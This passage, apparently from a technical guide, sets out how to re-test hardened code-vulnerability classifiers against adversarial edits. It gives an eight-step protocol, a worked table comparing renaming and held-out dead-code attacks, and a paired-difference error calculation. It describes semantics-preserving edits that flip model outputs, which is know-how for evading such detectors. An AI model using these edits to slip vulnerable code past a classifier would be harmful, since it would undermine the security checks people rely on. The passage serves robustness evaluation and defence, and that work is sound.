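Larger and newer models also struggle with pairs. In *TREAT* (2025), even the best language models had markedly lower balanced accuracy on pairs from PrimeVul than on single functions. When *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested detectors on recent vulnerabilities, two trained on Devign found all or nearly all the vulnerable functions, but only about 2% of their warnings were correct. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes models whose accuracy on pairs depends on how different the two texts look, so evaluators should report results for small patches separately.

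Most of these tests used ordinary models. Risse and Böhme didn't run the paired test on the models they had trained on edited code, so their results don't show whether hardening causes over-invariance in code models. A developer can check for it by running the original and hardened models on the same pairs. If the hardened model gives the same answer to both programs in more of the pairs, it has probably learned to ignore differences that matter.

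### A protocol for the re-test

The evaluator needs the original model, the hardened model and one fixed set of test programs. Neither the test programs nor edited versions of them may appear in the training data.

1. Freeze the whole defence, including any normaliser, filter or threshold. If the developer changes it later, repeat the attacks.
2. Measure clean accuracy for both models, along with precision and recall if the classes are uneven.
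3. Run new attacks on both models with the same edits and at least the original budget. Increase the budget until the share of flipped programs levels off.
4. Compare gradient-guided, probability-based and random searches to check for masked gradients.
5. Write at least one attack that takes the defence into account.
6. Test at least one family of edits that the developer used neither for training nor for choosing between versions of the model.
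7. Run both models on pairs of similar programs with different labels.
8. Record each result for each program, and report gains in percentage points as well as ratios.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist for defences in general.

Suppose a developer hardens a classifier by training it on renamed programs and reserves dead-code insertion for the re-test. The evaluator then attacks the original and hardened models on the same 1,000 programs.

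| Programs classified correctly | Original | Hardened | Change in points | Hardened ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 940 | 920 | −2 | 0.98 |
| New renaming attack | 100 | 400 | +30 | 4.0 |
| New dead-code attack (held out) | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.0 |

The first renaming attack flipped 840 of the original model's answers. If the hardened model is right on 756 of those old examples, a developer who reused them would report 90% robustness, although the model withstands a new search for renamings on only 40% of programs. Hardening improves robustness to renaming fourfold but does not improve robustness to dead-code insertion.

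The equal totals of 200 could still hide changes in individual programs. Suppose the hardened model survives the dead-code attack on 70 programs where the original failed, and fails on 70 where the original survived. With G programs gained, L lost and n tested, the change is (G − L)/n, and its standard error is

√(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n = √140 / 1,000, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from about −2.3 to +2.3 points. Treating the two results as if they came from different sets of programs would widen it to ±3.5 points, so the evaluator should compare the models program by program.

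An attacker who knows how the developer trained this model will insert dead code and succeed as often as before. The developer can add dead code to the training data, but must then hold out a different edit for the next re-test.
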